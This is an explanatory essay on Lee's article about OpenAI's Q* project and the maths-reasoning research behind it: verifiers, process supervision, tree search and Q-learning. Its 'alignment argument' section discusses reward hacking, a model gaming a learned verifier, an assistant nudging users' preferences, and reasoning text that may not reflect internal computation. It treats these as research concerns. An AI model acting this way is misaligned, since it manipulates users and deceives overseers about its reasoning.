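# Timothy B. Lee's article on the research behind OpenAI's Q* project

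## The Q* reports of November 2023 and Lee's article

Timothy B. Lee is a journalist with a master's degree in computer science who writes Understanding AI, a newsletter about how artificial intelligence works and how it is changing the world. He published "The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project" there on 7 December 2023, and the technology news site Ars Technica ran it a day later. Q* (pronounced "Q star") was an unpublished project at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. News of it had leaked two weeks earlier, just after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. The first reports connected the project with the firing. Lee tried to work out what Q* probably was from research papers that OpenAI and its competitors had already published.

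Lee earned the degree at Princeton and had reported for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica before starting the newsletter, according to his *About Timothy B. Lee*. He planned to use it partly for long explanations of the technology for people outside the field. The Q* article is one of these, and it relies on a few basic ideas.

### Language models, tokens and training

A large language model is a neural network (a program with a huge number of adjustable internal values) that predicts which piece of text comes next. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, describe how a model can use these predictions to hold a conversation. The model receives a film script that breaks off just before an AI assistant's reply. It predicts the next word, that word is added to the script, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

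Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Lee explained in Understanding AI that a language model treats "five" and "six" as tokens like "the" or "cat", and learns that 5+6=11 because this sequence appears thousands of times in its training text. It cannot learn a long calculation this way if nobody has written it down before. Language models in 2023 were therefore weak at arithmetic, which a pocket calculator does easily, and a model that could solve unfamiliar problems was news.

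The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including what it has written so far. Windows of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens were common in 2023, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, while the leading models of 2025 and 2026 can hold 200,000 to more than a million. Lee treats the window as the only place where a 2023 model could keep track of a problem it was working on.

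Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, adjusting it to take rewarded actions more often. Lee's example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to solve a Rubik's Cube. The software practised in simulation and could learn which movements helped from whether the simulated cube ended up solved. Developers also use the method on language models. Krešo Josić of the University of Houston points out that people's ratings of a model's answers steer it towards politeness, among other things.

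All of this adjusting happens during training, before the public can use the model. Using the model, which researchers call inference, normally leaves its internal values unchanged, however hard the question. The model can refer to earlier parts of a conversation because those words are still in its context window. Lee returns to this separation between training and inference near the end of his article, as one of two obstacles he thought OpenAI would have to overcome.

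### What The Information and Reuters reported

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. More than 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and on the following Tuesday the board agreed to rehire him. The two reports came out on Wednesday night.

The Information reported a technical breakthrough that had allowed OpenAI researchers to build Q*, a model able to solve maths problems it had not seen before. Reuters went further in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), citing two people familiar with the matter who said that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. It also reported that some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough in the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous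 systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. In a follow-up a week later, The Information called its own story "a tad more circumspect" than the one from Reuters.

The evidence for all this was thin, as Reuters acknowledged. A single anonymous source described what Q* could do, saying that with vast computing resources the model solved certain problems at the level of grade-school students, which made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters could not verify the claim. It had not seen the letter either, and the staff who supposedly wrote it did not respond. The two sources whoospoke about the letter called it one item on a longer list of the board's grievances, which included worries about commercialising advances before understanding their consequences.

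The best-supported detail was that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team, which multiple sources confirmed to Reuters. OpenAI had formed it by merging two earlier groups, Code Gen and Math Gen. One person said the team was looking for ways to improve the reasoning of existing models so that they could eventually do scientific work. This was an ordinary research programme, consistent with what OpenAI had been publishing.

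### The disputed letter

The same night, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing (*A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI*, 2023).

Accounts also differed on what Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told staff in a message about the press coverage. The Verge quoted Reuters as reporting that Murati told employees a letter about Q* had "precipitated the board's actions". A reprint of the Reuters story from 24 November has a weaker version, in which OpenAI only acknowledged to staff that the project and a letter existed. OpenAI's spokesperson disputed even this, saying Murati had told employees what the media stories were about without commenting on their accuracy.

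At the end of November 2023, two anonymous people supported one account, one supported the other, and no document was available. Speculation continued nonetheless. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) suggested that Altman might have been referring to Q* the day before the firing, when he told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room for a major advance. Altman had not named any project. Another letter appeared online describing Q* as a dangerous system capable of cracking encryption, but *Q*, AGI and a briefly unemployed CEO* (The Decoder) described the letter as a suspected fake.

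### Why the board fired Altman

Much better evidence has come out since. In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the board. It also found that the old board had not fired him over concerns about product safety or security, "the pace of development" or OpenAI's finances.

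If the pace of development was not a concern, then neither the letter nor the broader grievance that Reuters' sources described, about commercialising too fast, was behind the decision. The summary has an obvious weakness, though. OpenAI released it in the same statement in which it gave Altman his board seat back, and a company in that position would rather announce a quarrel about trust than a dangerous invention.

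The sworn testimony therefore matters more, because it comes from people who wanted Altman gone. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, voted for the firing. Lawyers questioned him in October 2025 in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's conversion into a for-profit. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirms that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, at their request, and that its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until a run of departures left a majority of the board "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

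That last answer explains the timing without Q*. The rumour was plausible mainly because the dates coincided. By Sutskever's account, the motive existed at least a year before the firing, and the make-up of the board provided the opportunity.

Sutskever repeated the substance of this in court on 11 May 2026. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board and that the way Altman behaved did not help with any "grand goal", such as building AGI safely, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Helen Toner, another of the directors who fired Altman, described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight, and said there was "no one single cause". Altman rejected the portrayal of him as dishonest, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a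 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case concerned the company's founding mission, not who was right in November 2023.

The complaints did touch on safety, but even there the charge was dishonesty. One section of Sutskever's memo said Altman had lied to Murati about an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that month. A researcher may still have written to the board about Q*, and Toner said there was "no one single cause" of the firing, so Q* could conceivably have been a minor one. But Lee had already noted in Understanding AI that reporting after 22 November had not connected the firing to Q*, and the later evidence supports this.

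### Lee's method and his opening judgements

Lee spent a few days reading before he joined the speculation. OpenAI had said nothing about how Q* worked, but it had published two papers about getting language models to solve maths word problems, and researchers elsewhere, including at Google's DeepMind, had been working on related ideas. Most of his article surveys that published work. He then offers a guess, roughly that Q* combined a language model with the kind of search that DeepMind's Go-playing program used, acknowledging that he has no inside sources.

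The method assumes that OpenAI's secret work grew out of public research by OpenAI and others. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, gave a reason to believe this. He argued that so many researchers were pursuing the same advances that OpenAI's staff were unlikely to have had ideas nobody else had. His remark appears in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*. Published papers can show which problem a laboratory is working on and which tools it has, but not whether something new had started to work in the autumn of 2023, which was what people cared about.

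Before reviewing the research, Lee wrote that he was "skeptical" that Q* was the crucial breakthrough that would lead to AGI, and that he "certainly" did not think it was a threat to humanity. But he thought it "might be" an important step towards an AI with general reasoning abilities.

The first and third judgements are compatible. A technique can make models much better at working through problems in many fields and still leave out something that general intelligence needs, and Lee ends his article by discussing what he thought was missing. He states the second judgement the most confidently of the three but supports it the least, giving no separate argument for it. Presumably he took it to follow from the first, since a system that does grade-school maths and is not about to become AGI is hard to see as a danger to humanity.

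### Lambert and Marcus

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had interpreted the clues the same way before Lee. In *The Q\* hypothesis*, published on 24 November, two days after the leak, Lambert (2023) guessed that the method had three components. The model would write out its reasoning in steps and branch into alternatives, a technique called Tree of Thoughts. A second model, called a process reward model, would score every step, not just the final answer. OpenAI would then use the scored reasoning for offline reinforcement learning, or training on attempts collected beforehand. Lambert suggested that the project needed the "vast computing resources" mentioned in the Reuters story because OpenAI was using AI instead of people to label each step.

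This is close to Lee's guess, with more engineering in it. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both writers were working from the same few papers. But Lambert had also been hearing about process reward models off the record for six months, and had picked up rumours within the field about OpenAI's training methods. He thought OpenAI was doing something powerful, but that it was "much smaller of a leap than people believe". He thought the excitement came from the hope of giving language models the self-play and look-ahead planning that had worked so well in games.

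Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had responded a day before Lambert and barely discussed the technical question. Marcus was "pretty skeptical" because of past experience. He argued that announced breakthroughs tend to work in some settings and fail in others, and that driverless cars were still not reliable enough for general use despite a string of breakthroughs. He was especially scornful of the jump from grade-school maths to fears for humanity. Because his argument did not rely on any information about Q*, it could not settle whether Q* was an exception. Marcus acknowledged that OpenAI could have a world-changing breakthrough and that he did not know enough about the details to judge with certainty, and he wrote that time would tell.

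His other example was OpenAI's robot hand, which had worked with a special cube full of sensors in a carefully controlled laboratory. A year or two later, the company quietly closed its robotics division. Lee brought up the same hand for a different purpose. OpenAI could train it at scale because a simulator could check automatically whether the cube was solved, and Lee wanted to know what could check a language model's work in the same way.

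## Step-by-step reasoning and answer checking, 2021 to May 2023

OpenAI's first published approach was to check solutions with a second language model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had one model write solutions to school maths problems and trained another, the verifier, to estimate how likely each solution was to be correct. They did this because a model that writes one token at a time could not go back and fix a mistake, so one early mistake could ruin the rest of the solution.

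### GSM8K and the first verifiers

They also released GSM8K, the set of problems they used. It contains 8,500 word problems written by people, about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the solver has to say how many each person gets (six). A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem.

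Language models could not reliably solve the GSM8K problems. Cobbe and colleagues finetuned (trained further) several sizes of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, on GSM8K examples. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) to solve 80% of the test problems. That is more than 50,000 times the 175 billion parameters in the largest GPT-3.

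The researchers trained a verifier to address this problem. They first finetuned the generator, the model that writes solutions, for only two passes through the training problems, because more passes made its solutions too similar to one another. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A program marked each solution right or wrong based only on its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict those marks. This avoided grading by hand, but a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct.

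For a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier rated highest. This way, a generator with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a finetuned model about 30 times larger, with 175 billion parameters, that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues thought that checking solutions was simpler than generating them, although Lee noted that one might expect a good verifier to be as hard to train as a good generator. They also found that a verifier much smaller than its generator still worked well, which suggested to them that the verifier often relied on fairly crude cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

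The small system took less computation to train than the large model but more to answer each problem. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so generating 100 solutions with the small model takes more than three times as much computation as generating one with the large model, even before the verifier checks them.

Accuracy rose as the generator wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. This is probably because a large enough set of solutions will include some wrong ones that the verifier rates as correct.

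OpenAI also gave some of the test problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%, while its system scored 55% on the same problems. By this measure, OpenAI had nearly reached the grade-school level that Reuters' source attributed to Q* in 2021. The system could also already solve unseen problems, as The Information reported of Q*, because none of GSM8K's test problems appear in its training set. The estimate of 10^16 parameters proved too high. In the month Lee's article appeared, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model of 1.3 billion parameters with a verifier, although that model had learned from problems and solutions written by the much more capable GPT-3.5.

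In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues also trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer without writing any steps, and its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Three months later, researchers at Google showed that large models could benefit from written steps without extra training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems before the question they wanted answered. Each example included the working as well as the question and answer used in ordinary prompting, and the model then wrote out its own working for the new question. They called these intermediate steps a chain of thought.

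One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. When the prompt included worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K. Li, Lin and colleagues report a rise from 17.9% to 58.1% in *Making Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. With eight worked examples, Google's largest model, PaLM, beat OpenAI's system, which combined a finetuned GPT-3 with a verifier and had used thousands of examples.

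Lee uses his own word problem to explain why this works. The reader has to find how many apples Charlie has at the end, and the problem is long enough that most readers will want to work it out on paper.

| What happens | Susan | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gives Susan five apples, then six more | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Susan eats three | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Susan gives Charlie three | 5 | 0 | 3 |
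| Susan gives Bob the rest | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Bob eats one | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob gives Charlie half of what is left | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| John gives Charlie seven | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Charlie gives Susan two-thirds | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Susan gives Charlie four | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Each row is easy to work out from the row above it, and Charlie ends up with eight. Written on one line, the calculation is ((5+6−3−3−1)/2+3+7)/3+4 = 8, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. Lee writes in Understanding AI that a language model has no separate "scratch space" to keep a result such as 11 while it works on the next step. If it writes the result down, the number becomes part of the text it is continuing, and each later step is short enough to resemble something in the training data.

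Tests by Wei and colleagues support Lee's explanation. When they prompted the model to write a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens but nothing useful to read back, it did about as well as with no steps. Writing the explanation after the answer did not help either. The steps seem to help because they contain intermediate results and come before the answer. But storing intermediate results cannot fully explain the benefit. When the model wrote only an equation before its answer, its GSM8K score hardly improved, apparently because turning the story into an equation was too hard without some reasoning in words.

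The technique helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Most models below 10 billion did worse with it, writing fluent but illogical steps. Even large models often made mistakes. The researchers read 50 incorrect solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and judged that 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence, while the rest were nearly right. They left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning.

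### DeepMind's comparison of outcomes and steps

They also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions with correct answers and found that two had reached them by coincidence. An automatic check of the final answer cannot catch such cases. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much this matters. Their DeepMind paper is the first thorough comparison of outcome supervision, which gives a model feedback only on its final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on every step. Lee leaves it out, although it bears directly on the later OpenAI paper he discusses.

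The researchers used GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. They counted both wrong final answers and right final answers reached with at least one faulty step. People had to read the solutions to find the faulty steps. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

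Each system below wrote 96 solutions per problem and then chose one, by majority vote if it had no verifier.

| How the system learned | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, plus a verifier trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, plus a verifier trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

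Imitation counts as process supervision here because the model learns from every line of the human solution. It barely improved the final answers but cut the rate of faulty reasoning by almost half. So if only the answer matters, outcome supervision is the better choice, since it needs only the final number for each problem instead of a full worked solution.

The two verifiers, however, behaved similarly. The outcome verifier learned only from final answers, yet its judgements agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They warned that the result might be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely produces a right answer.

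This was a weak test of process supervision for verifiers. The step-trained verifier started as a copy of the outcome-trained one and was then trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. The human raters also disagreed so often that the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% means very little.

DeepMind's best system answered 87.3% of GSM8K problems correctly a year before the Q* reports. AI systems could already solve most grade-school maths problems, so if Q* excited people at OpenAI, it was presumably because of how it solved them or how it improved with more computing.

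### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

OpenAI got a clearer result six months later. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison starting from GPT-4, with many more human labels and a considerably harder set of problems, MATH. Ilya Sutskever and Cobbe were among the co-authors.

OpenAI hired people to read solutions line by line and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. The training set had 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, to avoid wasting their time on obvious mistakes. They estimated from smaller experiments that this made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

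The resulting verifier gives every step a probability of being correct and multiplies these to score the whole solution. If three steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the solution scores about 0.38, so one doubtful step is enough to give it a low score. Multiplication also slightly penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 each come to 0.36, which ranks below the three-step solution even though no single step looks doubtful. Using the lowest step score instead would avoid this, giving the long solution 0.95 and the short one 0.40. The choice hardly affected OpenAI's results (78.2% with the product, 77.6% with the minimum), though *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) later found that the minimum worked better overall.

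For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the researchers had held back. The version that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) published at the ICLR machine-learning conference gives the scores:

| How the system chose its answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Verifier trained on steps | 78.2% |
| Verifier trained on outcomes | 72.4% |
| Majority vote, with no verifier | 69.6% |

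The step-trained verifier's lead over the outcome verifier grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. One problem asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator got right about once in a thousand attempts. Perhaps two of the 1,860 solutions were therefore correct, and the step-trained verifier ranked one of them first. It also made mistakes, such as approving a probability calculation that had counted only half of the favourable outcomes. On recent American school and competition exams in maths and science, which the models could not have seen in training, it still scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier.

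The researchers pointed out that the comparison was not quite fair, because the two verifiers had learned from different solutions. The outcome verifier had about ten times as many, while the step verifier's were specially chosen. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of verifier learned from the same solutions, with the large step verifier providing the labels instead of humans. Process supervision performed better at every quantity of data, which makes the result fairly convincing for maths.

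Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with DeepMind mainly to scale. In their data, a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and more process supervision does better. DeepMind had only 1,560 labelled solutions, which fits this explanation. They also write that process supervision needed less data in DeepMind's experiment, whereas Uesato and colleagues say that outcome supervision needed fewer labels. The two groups were probably counting different things. DeepMind's step verifier learned from few solutions, but people had to label each one, while a program could mark thousands of final answers.

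### The alignment argument

OpenAI also presented the result as good news for safety. A system rewarded for outcomes may learn to earn those rewards in ways its developers would not have approved. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, and the argument is that this should keep the reasoning readable. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, which researchers call an alignment tax, and a company under pressure to release the most capable model may be unwilling to use them. Here the safer method also scored higher. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", and said that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond it.

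DeepMind's paper gives a more specific version of the argument. An assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction could do well by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own, an action earns no reward for changing what they want later, so training gives the assistant no reason to cause such changes. But people then have to understand the actions well enough to judge them, which is difficult in the fields where they would most like help.

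The experiments offer limited support for these claims. OpenAI graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so the evidence that process supervision improves the reasoning comes mostly from DeepMind. OpenAI's announcement also says that process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, but in the paper the verifier only picked among solutions from a generator that stayed fixed. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning on the generator "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out. In that step, a model could start learning to write whatever the verifier scores highly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the verifier is itself a learned model and can be gamed. Uesato and colleagues also cautioned that written steps need not match what the network computes internally, so people who approve the text may not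 be approving the actual reasoning.

### The cost of labelling steps

Lee's reservation was more practical. A program can check a final answer against an answer key, but OpenAI had no good automatic way to check the intermediate steps, so it paid people to read them. Unlike the robot hand, which trained in a simulator, a language model learning from step labels could improve only as fast as people could label the steps.

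Lambert guessed that OpenAI had switched to AI labels. A small experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* had already used a model to do the labelling, although that model had learned from the human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), released in the same month as Lee's article, did without human labellers by judging each step by how often continuations from it reached the right answer. But people still did the labelling in OpenAI's most recent published work, and Lee concluded that if the company had found a way to do without them, it must have done so in the few months since May.

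## Tree search, AlphaGo and Lee's guess about Q*

A verifier helps a system choose among finished solutions, but some problems are hard to finish at all unless the solver can undo an earlier decision. Lee's example is a wedding reception with 15 guests and five tables of three, at which some guests refuse to sit together:

| Guest | Refuses to sit with |
|---|---|
| Alice | Bethany, Ellen, Kimmie |
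| Bethany | Margaret |
| Chuck | Nancy |
| Fiona | Henry, Chuck |
| Jason | Bethany, Donald |
| Grant | Ingrid, Nancy, Olivia |
| Henry | Olivia, Louise, Margaret |
| Louise | Margaret, Olivia |

GPT-4 put Alice, Chuck and Donald at the first table, Bethany, Fiona and Ellen at the second, and Jason, Grant and Ingrid at the third. It then got stuck because Henry, Louise and Margaret all refuse to sit with one another, so they needed three tables, and only two were left.

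Lee writes in Understanding AI that no specific step was a mistake, but the third table breaks a rule because Grant refuses to sit with Ingrid. Lee's point still holds if Kimmie takes Ingrid's place. Every table then follows the rules, and there are still only two tables left for Henry, Louise and Margaret.

The solution is to keep the first two tables and erase the third. That leaves nine guests and three tables, and 12 of the 280 possible seatings satisfy everyone. In one of them, Henry sits with Grant and Jason, Louise with Ingrid and Nancy, and Margaret with Olivia and Kimmie.

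Problems of this kind are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Lee's puzzle has about 1.4 million possible seatings, few enough for an ordinary program to check them all, but the number rises very quickly as guests are added. A language model can backtrack by writing that an attempt has failed and starting again. But the failed attempts fill its context window, and Lee thought this approach would not scale well (though OpenAI's o1 model later solved the puzzle). He suggested giving the model a "backspace key" to delete its last few steps, along with a record of the combinations it had already tried.

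### Tree of Thoughts

Researchers at Princeton and DeepMind had published something similar in May 2023. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, treat a problem as a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch adds one step, which they call a thought. An ordinary program manages the tree and sends the language model short prompts:

1. Propose: the model suggests several possible next steps from a partial solution.
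2. Score: the same model judges how likely each result is to lead to a full solution.
3. Expand: the program keeps the most promising results and asks for next steps from those.
4. Backtrack: if a branch looks hopeless, the program returns to the previous node and tries another.

None of this requires extra training. In the wedding example, a model that scored the third table accurately would detect that three guests who cannot share a table remain and only two tables are free, so the program would drop that branch immediately.

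Their best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 proposed equations and rated each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept the five best results at each stage. The researchers used 100 fairly hard puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
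|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4% |
| Chain of thought, majority vote over 100 attempts | 9% |
| Chain of thought, at least one of 100 attempts correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one result per stage | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

The usual comparison, 74% against 4%, is between tree search and a single, much cheaper attempt. The 49% from 100 attempts is a fairer baseline, since those attempts generated slightly more text than the tree search did, although they cost $0.47 per puzzle against $0.74. Tree search still did clearly better. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts failed at the first equation. A player who opens with 4 + 9, for example, is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

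The Game of 24 did not test backtracking, however, because the program carried five results forward at each stage and never returned to the ones it had dropped. Yao and colleagues tested backtracking on small crosswords, where the full method got 60% of the words right and a version that could not backtrack got 20%. Even the full method completed only four of 20 crosswords. GPT-4 evaluated entries unreliably, sometimes rejecting correct ones because it did not recognise rare words such as "agend".

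On 100 problems from GSM8K, OpenAI's grade-school maths set, tree search scored 90% and chain of thought scored 86%. Problems like these rarely need backtracking, so if Q* was a form of tree search, it is odd that the grade-school maths results Reuters reported would have impressed anyone.

### AlphaGo and the parallel with verifiers

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose its moves by simulating thousands of continuations from the current position. Go has far too many continuations to examine them all, so AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow the search. The policy network predicted which moves were most promising, and the program spent most of its simulations on those. The value network estimated which side was ahead in the resulting positions. AlphaGo then worked backwards from these estimates to pick a move.

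In a simplified example, AlphaGo is choosing between moves A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The replies to A leave AlphaGo with a 70% or 35% chance of winning, and the replies to B leave it with 55% or 50%. Move A offers the best single outcome, but working backwards from the opponent's replies shows that B is better, because a good opponent would hold AlphaGo to 35% after A and 50% after B.

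Lee saw "an obvious parallel" between AlphaGo and OpenAI's maths research. The generator corresponds to the policy network and the verifier to the value network. A system that used a generator and a verifier to guide a search like Tree of Thoughts might reason about problems somewhat as AlphaGo reasoned about Go.

The parallel is looser for a verifier that checks individual steps, like the one OpenAI described in May 2023, because it estimates whether a step is correct, while a value network estimates whether the player can still win from the current position. Seating Jason, Grant and Kimmie at one table is a correct step that makes the puzzle unsolvable, so a step checker should give it a high score and a value network a low one. The step scores in *Math-Shepherd* are closer to those of AlphaGo's value network because they are based on whether continuations succeeded.

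By the time of the leak, other researchers had built a small system of this kind. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) describes policy and value networks trained through tree search on 1,225 Game of 24 puzzles and tested on 137 others. The general idea was public, so any breakthrough at OpenAI would have had to come from making it work on a wider range of problems.

### The name

Lee explains only the letter Q in the project's name. In 2013 DeepMind trained a neural network to play Atari video games by trial and error, using a method it called deep Q-learning. The Q function estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, such as the points likely to follow from pushing the joystick left. DeepMind used Q again in its 2016 AlphaGo paper, for the estimate of how likely a move was to lead to victory.

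In the standard notation, Q* is the best achievable Q function, meaning the reward a player can expect by taking an action and then playing perfectly. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which for a puzzle with no element of chance is:

Q*(s, a) = r + γ × max Q*(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that results. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A move is worth what it earns now plus the worth of the best move after it.

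Q-learning starts with rough estimates and adjusts them towards this equation after each action, at a learning rate α:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a))

The Game of 24 can serve as an example. *Everything of Thoughts* gives a reward of 1 for a valid solution and −1 for anything else. Suppose a system has 4, 4 and 10 left and plays 10 − 4, which leaves 4 and 6. Its old estimate for this action is 0.2, and it values the best next action, 4 × 6, at 0.9. The puzzle is not over, so r is 0. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 − 0.2) = 0.55. The estimate rises before the system has earned any reward because the system places a high value on the next action. With enough practice, the estimate should approach its true value of 1, while the estimate for opening with 4 + 9 should approach −1.

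The star could mean "optimal", as it does in the Bellman equation. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, a forum post that collected early theories, lists both this reading and the theory that the name combines Q-learning with A\*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. A\* always extends the route with the lowest total of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. Lambert was confident of the A\* reading and thought it would be "silly" to name a project after the optimal value function. One commenter on the forum post pointed to a published algorithm called Q\* search that already combined Q-learning with A\*.

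The name Q* is weak evidence for either the A* reading or the optimal-value reading. The first suits a project about search, and Yao and colleagues had compared Tree of Thoughts to A*. The second suits a project about reinforcement learning equally well, and code names need not describe anything.

### Lee's guess and his clues

Lee guessed that OpenAI was trying to give a large language model "AlphaGo-style search", and "ideally" to train the combined system with reinforcement learning. He was fairly confident about the search, but presented the training as something OpenAI would want to add if it could.

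One of Lee's clues was an interview that Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief scientist, gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023. Legg said that "to do really creative problem-solving, you need to start searching", citing move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Most experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be strong. According to Legg, AlphaGo had rated the move unlikely but plausible, and its search then revealed how good it was. This is a good argument for search, but it comes from OpenAI's main rival, so it is evidence of what the field was trying to do and only weak evidence about Q* itself.

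OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown in 2023 is a better clue to Q*. Brown had developed the first AI to play poker at a superhuman level and then, at Meta, one that played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. In June, Brown posted about plans to make the self-play and reasoning methods from these games "truly general". Brown had already pointed out in a February interview with Imbue (2023) that laboratories were spending more and more on training while the cost of each answer stayed fixed, and said that a general way to use extra computation at inference could "unlock a lot of potential".

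Brown conceded that such a method might make inference 1,000 times slower and more expensive, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved. According to *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a ChatGPT answer without reasoning cost less than a penny, so 1,000 times as much would still be under ten dollars.

The question about the Riemann hypothesis was a good one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude model, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, published in Lee's newsletter. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can check. Independent mathematicians verified it a day later. Laboratories do now use computation on this scale. OpenAI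 ran a team of AI agents for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous one, according to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Even counting only one agent, that is some 30,000 times as long as a chatbot that answers in ten seconds.

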